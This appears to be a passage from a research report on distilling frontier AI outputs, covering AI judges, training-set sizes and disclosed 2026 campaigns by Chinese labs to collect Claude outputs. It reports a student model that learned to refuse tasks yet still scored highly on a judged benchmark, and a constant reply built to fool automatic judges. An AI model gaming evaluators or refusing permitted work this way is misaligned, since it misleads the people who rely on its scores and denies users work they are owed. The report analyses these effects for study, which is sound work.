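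$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between MiniMax judges' votes ($\rho$) at about 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. For the small Qwen3, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### The constant reply that beat real models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a program that gave the same meaningless reply to every prompt. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, while the best verified real model won 57.5%. The correction raised the program's win rate from 76.9% because its reply was short. The program also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above the best real models. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons, so the high scores depended on a reply designed to mislead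 the judge.

Later remedies are partial. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses newer judges and adjusts for length and formatting, but that doesn't show the trick would fail on it. AlpacaEval's default judge is still the GPT-4 Turbo version that the trick fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that leading general models still accepted some nearly empty replies as correct, while judges trained to reject such replies did much better.

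A follower choosing between versions of its own model has no reason to cheat, but it could select for a judge's weaknesses by accident. In an extreme case from reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' student model learned to refuse tasks and still scored highly on Arena-Hard. Selection puts much less pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, because it can only choose among existing versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) revised research proposals over six rounds of a judge's feedback and found no sign that the proposals had become tailored to that judge. Their test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and a development programme may run for far more than six rounds.

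### When the provider changes the judge

A follower that uses a judge for months depends on it staying the same. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that providers can update a model without notice or withdraw it, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o, the judge for m-Arena-Hard. Recording which version of a judge graded a test can also be difficult. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses GPT-5.4-mini, for which OpenAI returns no exact version number, so it records only the model's name and the date. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for judged evaluations, calls for both, along with an open alternative and a plan for retiring the system.

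Changing the judge can affect scores more than changing the model under test. The MeditronFO team used two open-weight judges to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort. OpenAI had published scores for the same model at the same setting, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Judge | All of HealthBench | Hard conversations | Shared criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
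| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Moving from low to high reasoning raised OpenAI's figure for the whole benchmark by 4.6 points, less than the 6.9 points from switching the grader from GPT-4.1 to Gemma. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation but stricter on criteria shared between conversations, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the two graders' scores comparable.

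Zhang and Yang tested the effect of replacing a judge with a newer version. GPT-5.5 scored a pool of research proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, and the two put 33% of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Rescaling the scores reduced this to 19%. Newer judges aren't always stricter. Qwen 3.6, for example, was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. In three pairs of open-weight judges, switching to the newer version changed between 37% and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. Part of that was noise, since running the same judge twice also gives a somewhat different set, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points.

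Rescaling works when all the scores have moved together. If their order has changed, the follower has to grade its saved answers again. Mistral-Small 3.2 could not do the job at all, because it gave 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a different comment on each. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 200 test gradings are enough to tell these cases apart before a new judge is used for important decisions.

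Some judges stay stable. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, checked GPT-4.1 against doctors' gradings from HealthBench. Its agreement score was 0.707, compared with the 0.709 that HealthBench's makers originally reported.

### A small number of ordinary requests

Comparing one new version with the current release on 500 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, takes 1,000 requests. The 30 versions in the ten-round example would take 30,000, far fewer than the 512,000 verdicts of a live reinforcement learning run. At the $0.47 per thousand verdicts that Lushtaku and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.1 Flash, the 30,000 requests would cost about $14. The follower can also use a slow batch service, because the comparisons don't hold up a training run.

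Ordinary customers can send more requests than that. The study of Google's medical summaries sent 41,180 requests to GPT-4.1, one for each criterion, to grade 3,474 answers against an average of 12 criteria each. Any company that tests a chatbot before release sends similar requests. Even if a provider blocked all of a follower's requests, a public leaderboard could still run the same proprietary judge on the follower's model.

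These requests strongly influence the student, but most of that influence may not require a frontier model. On HealthBench's physician gradings, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, almost level with GPT-4.1. Specialist subjects may be an exception. In the Arabic benchmark, GPT-5.4 came closest of five judges to the human experts' scores, with an average difference of 10.2 points, and the other four all scored too generously. Measuring the judge's influence properly would require two development programmes that differed only in the judge, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

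## How many frontier outputs each use needs

Published counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even for the same use, partly because people count different things. A project that collects 59,000 solutions and trains on 1,000 of them may report either number, and an agent session can be counted as one output or as dozens of exchanges.

### Results from a thousand examples or fewer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote 200 themselves. None came from a frontier model, so the result shows how little data fine-tuning can need but does not measure the value of frontier outputs. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer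 LIMA's answers to those of a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Such ratings are a poor guide to correctness, so LIMA is weak evidence about anything beyond style and format.

Later projects used tests with answer keys. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from eight of the 30 problems to 15. It reached 56.7% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and appended "Wait" to its reasoning. A model trained on all 59,000 traces they had collected solved only one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. Gemini itself scored 60.0%, so the fine-tuned model may not have had much left to learn from it.

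In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems and reported that its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Training it instead on the 114,000 examples of an early OpenThoughts set raised the score to 50.2%, and training it on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of contest problems, lowered it to 6.5%.

LIMO has not always outperformed larger sets. A 7-billion-parameter student did better when Guha and colleagues trained it on their own later data than when they trained it on LIMO. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO with lower-quality OpenThoughts data on small students. In the basic setup, one student averaged 3.3% on two years of AIME problems with either set, and LIMO's advantage came mainly from the easier MATH benchmark. That advantage shrank with more capable students. Sets of LIMO's size remain popular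 for experiments. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) used three, with 800 to 1,000 examples each, to compare ways of generating reasoning.

The most extreme result comes from Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 sessions in which GPT-5 worked with human partners on software and research tasks. GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training it instead on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%.

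This result calls for caution because AgencyBench has just ten tasks, and the 78 sessions came from the same harness that the team used for testing. One task is to build the board game Gomoku, from basic rules to an advanced computer opponent, and the paper's example of a user request is nearly identical. If that request was among the 78, the student was trained on a close match for one of its test tasks. The average gain on the seven other benchmarks was small, from 42.1% to 45.6% with the harness and from 48.7% to 50.0% without it.

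### Outputs that never reached the training set

Gemini answered 59,029 questions before Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. Two Qwen models then attempted the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts so that the team could drop any question either model had solved. That left 24,496, which Claude sorted by subject. If Claude graded two attempts at each of the 51,581 questions and sorted only the survivors, the frontier models produced

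$$59{,}029 + 2 \times 51{,}581 + 24{,}496 = 186{,}687$$

outputs, or about 187 for each example in the training set. The selection clearly helped. A student trained on 1,000 of the same traces picked at random scored 36.7%, four problems fewer than with the chosen set.

A developer repeating this work could use fewer frontier outputs. Most of the questions had reference answers, so a program or an open-weight judge could have done much of Claude's grading. Filtering for difficulty before asking Gemini would have cut the number of Gemini answers to about 25,000. Cutting it to 1,000 would have been hard, because the final selection favoured questions with long traces, and the team had to collect the traces to measure their length.

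LIMO generated many more outputs that its final count leaves out, but none came from a proprietary service. The team started with tens of millions of problems and ran a small Qwen model on them, then ran stronger models such as DeepSeek R1 on the remaining problems. A follower that screens problems this way pays for its own computing, and a provider would see only the requests for final solutions.

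LIMI used 78 requests. Developers and researchers supplied 60, and the other 18 came from several thousand that GPT-5 wrote based on real changes to software. The annotators repeated each session until it succeeded, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. The successful sessions averaged 42,400 tokens. If each exchange took about 1,000 tokens, as in SWE-Gym's sessions, the 78 sessions would amount to about 3,300 exchanges.

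Hidden outputs can also come from a different company's model than the visible ones. QwQ-32B wrote the traces in OpenThoughts3, but Guha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to find hard mathematics questions. They had it answer up to three million candidate questions and kept those with the longest answers. The finished set has 850,000 mathematics examples with 16 answers per question, so GPT-4.1-mini's answers were used to pick about 53,000 questions.

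### Drawing out an ability the model already has

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Gudibande and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that the model has already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that training on 1,000 traces activates it. Ye and colleagues add that the number of examples needed depends on how much the model already knows, not on how hard the task is.

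Their best evidence is an experiment with an older model, Qwen1.5, which also has 32 billion parameters. Trained on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, which had seen better mathematics and code in pretraining. The comparison is suggestive, but the two models may differ in other ways, and without a starting score for Qwen1.5, readers can't tell how much it gained.

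Training on wrong solutions also supports the hypothesis. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set were correct. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated a teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct. After 16 passes through the data, the student trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.3% on AIME 2025, while the student trained on correct traces scored 37.3% and 34.2%. If the students were learning mathematics from the traces, the wrong ones should have been less useful, although they may still have contained plenty of good reasoning.

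The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters cite three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is, or that a good prompt is. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such successes show only that superficial methods work to some degree, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial.

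One way to make it testable is to ask whether the base model ever solves the problems that the student solves. If a model fails $n$ times in a row, its success rate $p$ is probably below the value at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or roughly

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

If a base model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 0.3%. If a student trained on 1,000 traces then solved many such problems half the time, it would mean little to say that the base model already had the ability.

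Muennighoff and colleagues ran a weaker test, taking the base model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each question. The base model still did worse than the fine-tuned model. But a correct answer that appears five times in 64 can easily be outvoted, so this result doesn't refute the hypothesis. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raises a model's chance of at least one success in many attempts, which is stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

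The hypothesis also predicts that scores should level off once the examples have drawn out what the model knows.

### Scores that keep rising

The gains from training on more outputs often don't level off. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter students on between 1,000 and 500,000 traces from DeepSeek R1, covering many subjects besides mathematics. Performance improved steadily with the amount of data, even when they picked the questions at random. Choosing harder questions that required a variety of strategies led to better performance with the same number of traces. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, scores rose as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600, and training on the final set of 1.2 million raised them further.

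The s1 paper's own comparison with other 32-billion-parameter models shows how quickly the returns diminish.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% |
| s1, without "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The first 1,000 examples were associated with seven more solved problems, the next 16,000 with about four more, and the last 783,000 with about three more. The models had different makers and teachers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. Sky-T1, another model trained on 17,000 examples, scored only 43.3%.

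Agent sessions follow a similar pattern. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on up to 100,000 sessions from the open-weight GLM-4.7. Going from 31,600 to 100,000 sessions raised the model's score by 7.7 points on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and by 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Those gains depended on having more task descriptions. When the team collected more sessions on the same tasks, the two scores changed by +3 and −2 points, within the margin of error. One of its sources had only 997 questions, so the team used a language model to rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions. Scores then began to rise again, even though the new versions contained no new underlying problems. A larger set isn't always better. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the student trained on the 100,000 sessions scored 44.8%, while the one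 trained on the 264,000 examples behind Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal scored 40.9%.

Neither of these curves measures leverage, because the main teachers were open-weight models. Raoof and colleagues did compare five teachers, including GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student.

A follower can make do with fewer outputs by training on each one more times. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how often the student saw each example. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters averaged 39% on three reasoning benchmarks after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass through 51,200. Much of the gain came from models learning to end their answers. They finished 89% of their answers after 32 passes, but only 24% after a single pass.

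A developer with 51,200 examples would normally train on them more than once, so this result doesn't show that more data is useless. When Kopiczko and colleagues used a good teacher and allowed four times as many updates, the best results were clearly higher and came from larger sets. With a very weak teacher, the extra data and training didn't help. Still, a rival developer that can make only a limited number of requests can get far more from each answer by training on it repeatedly.

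Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of outputs needed. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 sessions and then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 tasks. The student averaged 27.9% across seven benchmarks, about the same as the 27.4% averaged by a student trained on 100,000 sessions. A developer using this method would need tasks with working verifiers.

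*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that fine-tuning on more examples still improves performance, despite the results with 1,000 examples, but that the gains eventually stop on the hardest questions.

The small-set results and the rising curves are compatible if some of what fine-tuning teaches takes fewer examples than the rest. A few hundred traces can teach a strong base model to reason at length, check its work and finish, which greatly improves its score on a narrow test such as AIME. Weaker base models and broader subjects need more examples, and so does closing the remaining gap with the teacher.

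### Quantities for each use

The table gives the range for each use, drawn from the projects and worked examples in this and earlier sections. The ranges show how much developers collected or would collect, and few developers tested whether less would have been enough. The ranges for examples and sessions exclude discarded outputs.

Some of the token counts are estimates. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives average lengths of 5,058 tokens for s1's examples, 7,126 for LIMO's and 10,038 for a later version of s1 with traces from DeepSeek R1. The upper figure for reasoning traces is based on the 10,038-token average. The figures for tasks are based on an assumed 2,000 tokens each, and those for labels, grades and comparisons on an assumed 2,300 each, mostly for reading the answers.

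| Use | Outputs | Tokens | One-off or recurring | Evidence on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 1,000 to 940,000 | 0.75 million to 1 billion | One-off | Good for style, weaker for knowledge; the smallest set was mostly human-written |
| Reasoning traces | 800 to 1.2 million | 5 million to 12 billion | One-off | The best of any use, but mostly from open-weight teachers |
| Agent sessions | 78 to 207,000 | 3 million to 4 billion | One-off, with additions for new tools | One good curve; the 78-session result is weak |
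| Tasks and tests | 50,000 to 460,000 | 100 million to 900 million | Occasional, as the student outgrows old tasks | Poor on how many need a frontier author |
| Preference labels | 7,500 to 64,000 | 17 million to 150 million | One-off, or in batches to update a copied judge | Fair, mainly from one story-writing experiment |
| Live grades | 13,000 to 512,000 per run | 30 million to 1.2 billion | Throughout every run | Simple arithmetic from the size of a run |
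| Comparisons of finished versions | 500 to 30,000 | 1 million to 70 million | Every round of development | Sound statistics, but few developers report totals |

The number of exchanges can be much higher than the number of outputs. At 20 turns each, 100,000 agent sessions take two million exchanges.

### Anthropic's unpublished figure

The companies that sell frontier model outputs may have the best evidence on how many each use needs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research achieved this with fewer exchanges than the disclosed campaigns collected. It doesn't give the number of exchanges, the student model, the training method, the benchmark or the size of the gain.

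"Fewer" is imprecise, since the campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million. The claim is easy to believe for the large ones. Public experiments show clear gains from a thousand reasoning traces, and the smallest campaign's 400,000 exchanges would be enough for 20,000 agent sessions of 20 turns each. Anthropic's statement doesn't address whether Claude's outputs help more than an open-weight teacher's would.

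Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a curve of one student model's performance after training on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of Claude's traces, next to a curve for the same student trained on an open-weight teacher's traces. It may have good reason not to, because followers could also learn from the first curve how many traces to buy.

### What a limit on volume would stop

If a provider limits each customer to 50,000 exchanges a month and can tell which accounts belong to the same customer, collecting 1.2 million reasoning traces would take two years. Collecting 100,000 agent sessions of 20 turns each would take more than three years. A live reinforcement learning run that needs 512,000 verdicts would take over ten months, which rules it out in practice because the student model would be idle for most of that time.

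Under the same limit, a follower could buy 17,000 reasoning traces, enough for most of the gain in the AIME comparison, and have 33,000 exchanges left that month. Those would cover the 7,500 gradings for a copied judge and about 25 comparisons between model versions, at 1,000 requests each. The s1 project used 187,000 outputs, which would have taken nearly four months under this limit. A follower that screened the questions with its own models would finish much sooner.

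A lower limit would catch more of these uses, but 50,000 exchanges is already too few for many ordinary customers. The study of Google's medical summaries sent 41,180 requests to GPT-4.1 for a single evaluation. A company with 200 programmers whose coding agents each make 300 requests a day would exceed the monthly limit on the first day.

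## What disclosed campaigns against US models show

Much of the public evidence about large-scale distillation comes from Anthropic, one of the companies whose models rivals have copied. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In September it described further activity by all three, and by Alibaba, Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts, with daily averages where the company gave dates.

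| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | 13 million | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
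| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The 28.8 million figure comes from Anthropic's June 10 letter to a Senate committee, described in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Adding it to the 151 million would count May and early June twice. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, more than triple the earlier pace. Otherwise, Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

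Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds the September counts up to roughly 190 million exchanges. Some counts cover two weeks and others three months, so they are a poor guide to which laboratory relied on Claude most. A 20-turn agent session counts as 20 exchanges, so Alibaba's 151 million could be 151 million separate answers or about 7.5 million sessions of that length. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to assign exchanges to one laboratory.

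### Answers and reasoning to copy

Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes collected examples for fine-tuning. Alibaba gathered written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Its requests focused on software engineering, long agent tasks and kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips). Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected Opus's reasoning.

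A provider normally can't see what happens to its answers. Anthropic nevertheless knows which models Alibaba trained, perhaps partly because the laboratories also used Claude for programming. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic could presumably read that code like any other request.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi or DeepSeek models. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Forwarding is an easy way to get realistic prompts because customers supply them, but some exchanges may have served a customer and never entered a training set. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. At that rate, forwarding would account for about 12% of Moonshot's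 23 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the rest went to each use.

Xiaomi kept its customers' sessions with its own models and later replayed them to Claude. Anthropic found no sign that customers received Claude's answers. Replaying sessions has an advantage over collecting a teacher model's own work because the examples start from situations that the student model and its users created.

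SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had logged other people's sessions with Claude. These purchases don't add to a count of SenseTime's own exchanges with Claude, because the original customers made the requests. Anthropic gives no exchange count for SenseTime, and none for MiniMax after February.

Before February, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects. Any competent chatbot could write those, so DeepSeek presumably gained almost nothing by using Claude rather than another model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which shows that it expected the newer model to be a better teacher. The experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as teachers show that such expectations can be wrong.

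### Tasks, tests and environments

Three laboratories used Claude to create material for reinforcement learning (RL) or for generating more training examples. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Alibaba had it help develop RL environments, though Anthropic doesn't say which parts Claude wrote. Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' software environments from records of their sessions, and write both sides of imaginary conversations between a developer and a model.

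Xiaomi's reconstruction of projects from session records could turn one customer's debugging session into a reusable training task. A session record contains the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results, but a student model can't practise on a record alone. If Claude can rebuild enough of the original project for it to run, the student can attempt the same job repeatedly and a verifier can score each attempt. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi wanted data for reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, which fits this purpose, but it doesn't report how many of the rebuilt environments worked.

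Exchange counts are almost useless for judging this kind of use. In February Anthropic listed "tens of thousands of unique tasks" among the things distillers want. If writing and repairing a task takes ten requests, 50,000 tasks take 500,000 requests, or 0.3% of Alibaba's total. The student model could then make millions of attempts at those tasks without sending any of them through Claude. A laboratory could therefore stop collecting answers, cut its traffic by 99% and still get most of what it needs from Claude for reinforcement learning.

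Zhipu's researchers used public lists of software vulnerabilities to create capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system. They had another US company's leading model solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 grade its answers. A program can usually check whether the solver succeeded, because such challenges tend to hide a short string of text for the solver to find. Claude's grades may have helped to pick solutions with sound reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't give the criteria.

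Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal software for developing models and to research new model architectures. This work improved Alibaba's ability to develop models but didn't produce training examples, so it isn't distillation in the usual sense. It may have been just as valuable as distillation, and an open-weight coding agent might have been able to do much of it.

### Cleaning, filtering and grading

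Zhipu's campaign is the clearest evidence that a follower may use a frontier model mostly to process data. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and reported that most of them served to clean distilled outputs. That would be more than 1.5 million exchanges, but Anthropic counted 770,609 in the cleaning step over the same ten days and doesn't reconcile the two figures.

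The number of exchanges can overstate how much training data a laboratory acquired. If Claude writes a solution, cleans it, scores it and then checks the final version, the laboratory has made four exchanges and gained at most one training example. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter other training data, and some of those exchanges will have led it to discard the example.

The most direct evidence of grading for reinforcement learning concerns DeepSeek's campaign. According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek sent Claude rubric-based grading tasks that made it act as a reward model. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading tasks. Even if each one produced a verdict, they would have covered only 146 steps of a training run in which the student model writes 1,024 answers per step. But 150,000 verdicts would be plenty for a preference dataset or for training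 a model to imitate Claude's grading. The volume therefore fits stored labels better than live grading throughout a full run, which is consistent with Lambert's doubts about live grading.

DeepSeek's later campaign was large enough that volume alone would no longer rule out live grading. In July it averaged about 600 exchanges a minute for two weeks. At that pace, 512,000 verdicts would take a little over 14 hours. But Anthropic describes the traffic as forwarded requests and the collection of reasoning, and doesn't mention grading.

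Xiaomi and Zhipu both used Claude to judge answers. Those judgments could have become preference labels, rewards or evaluation results, and it is unclear from the disclosures which. Anthropic reports no case of a laboratory using Claude to choose between finished versions of its own model. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, since a few thousand comparisons are hard to spot among millions of other requests.

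### From exchanges to better models

In an Interconnects essay responding to the February disclosure, Lambert called the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed". He argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on the company's next model and were probably the work of a small team. Moonshot and MiniMax collected much more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that they got 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

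Lambert's estimate is probably too high as a measure of new text. Both laboratories mainly wanted agent sessions, and a harness resends the whole history at every turn. In a 19-turn session that adds 1,000 tokens per turn, the average exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, but only 1,000 of them are new. At that rate, the 16.4 million exchanges contain about 16 billion new tokens, somewhat less than the Olmo 3 set. Lambert's range would be about right if most exchanges were single questions with very long reasoning.

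The argument about DeepSeek has the opposite weakness. 150,000 samples is small for a whole training programme, but the s1 project got a large gain from only 1,000 reasoning traces. Lambert's conclusion may still be right. DeepSeek had little to gain from Claude, however many requests it sent, if open-weight models could write and grade much of the same material nearly as well.

Lambert also argued that distillation wasn't crucial to these laboratories' post-training, and particularly that its effect wouldn't show up clearly as months gained on American developers. The laboratories still have to run reinforcement learning themselves, and their published research shows that they are good at it. That part of the argument doesn't depend on the February counts, so the much larger September counts don't weaken it. Lambert's judgment that the campaigns had a mixed impact needs more caution now,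 because it was based on about 16 million exchanges and the September report adds more than eleven times as many.

Alibaba's behaviour is some evidence that Claude's outputs were valuable training data. The company already had good alternatives in-house, since it makes QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models, which many open projects chose as teachers. It still sent Claude nearly three million requests on its busiest day, so it presumably thought the answers were worth the money and the risk of exposure. But a laboratory will also buy data of modest value if the price is low enough, and nobody outside Alibaba can measure how much Qwen improved, because that would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once with Qwen's own.

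### Is distillation "the core"?

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies described this extraction as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that it significantly shortens development and lowers costs.

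The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A laboratory might send a hundred million requests because they are cheap and slightly useful, or use a few thousand to decide which version of its model to keep. Scale is only a rough measure of effort and doesn't show how much the requests helped. The claim also fits poorly with what DeepSeek has published. Its V3.2 model, for example, improved by training on agent tasks it had written itself. Frontier outputs could still have been central to its fine-tuning data, or to other companies' models, but exchange counts can't establish that.

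The advisory's details need care too, because some of the models it lists came out too late for the original R1 to have been trained on their outputs. It names a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Claude 3.7 (February), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September).

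The list covers R1 and V3 together, and the agencies may have meant the updated R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 and the new versions of V3 it released later that year. That would be an innocent explanation for part of the discrepancy. But three of the models still came out after "mid-2025", when the collection supposedly ended, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, even though that model is open-weight and Moonshot did not need unauthorized access to train on its outputs. The list also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are two names for the same Google model. The agencies may have listed every American model whose outputs they connected with Moonshot, including those it was free to use.

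One of the advisory's most specific claims is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The White House had made a similar accusation in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anthropic's September report gives the claim little direct support. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, but doesn't name the laboratory. The Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it because of Fable's safeguards. The government may have had other evidence.

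These faults don't undermine the basic allegation that the companies trained on American models' outputs. Anthropic's descriptions of individual pipelines support it better than the advisory's lists do. The advisory's labels for what each company took, such as "SFT optimization" for DeepSeek and reinforcement learning for Moonshot, are too vague to show whether a model wrote examples, invented tasks or graded attempts.

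### Replies from the companies and from China

DeepSeek's most specific denials predate the 2026 accusations. Its researchers told the referees of their R1 paper that the model hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that the base model would have absorbed AI-written text from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

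Both statements are narrow. The V3-Base statement covers only pretraining, but most uses of a frontier model come after pretraining. The R1 statement covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used other companies' models, or used OpenAI's for other kinds of data or for grading. Neither statement covers the allegations about what DeepSeek did with Claude in 2026.

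The companies said less when the later accusations appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba also hadn't answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published its story on the June letter. That story, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the AI industry research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic named less than three months later. Tian called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

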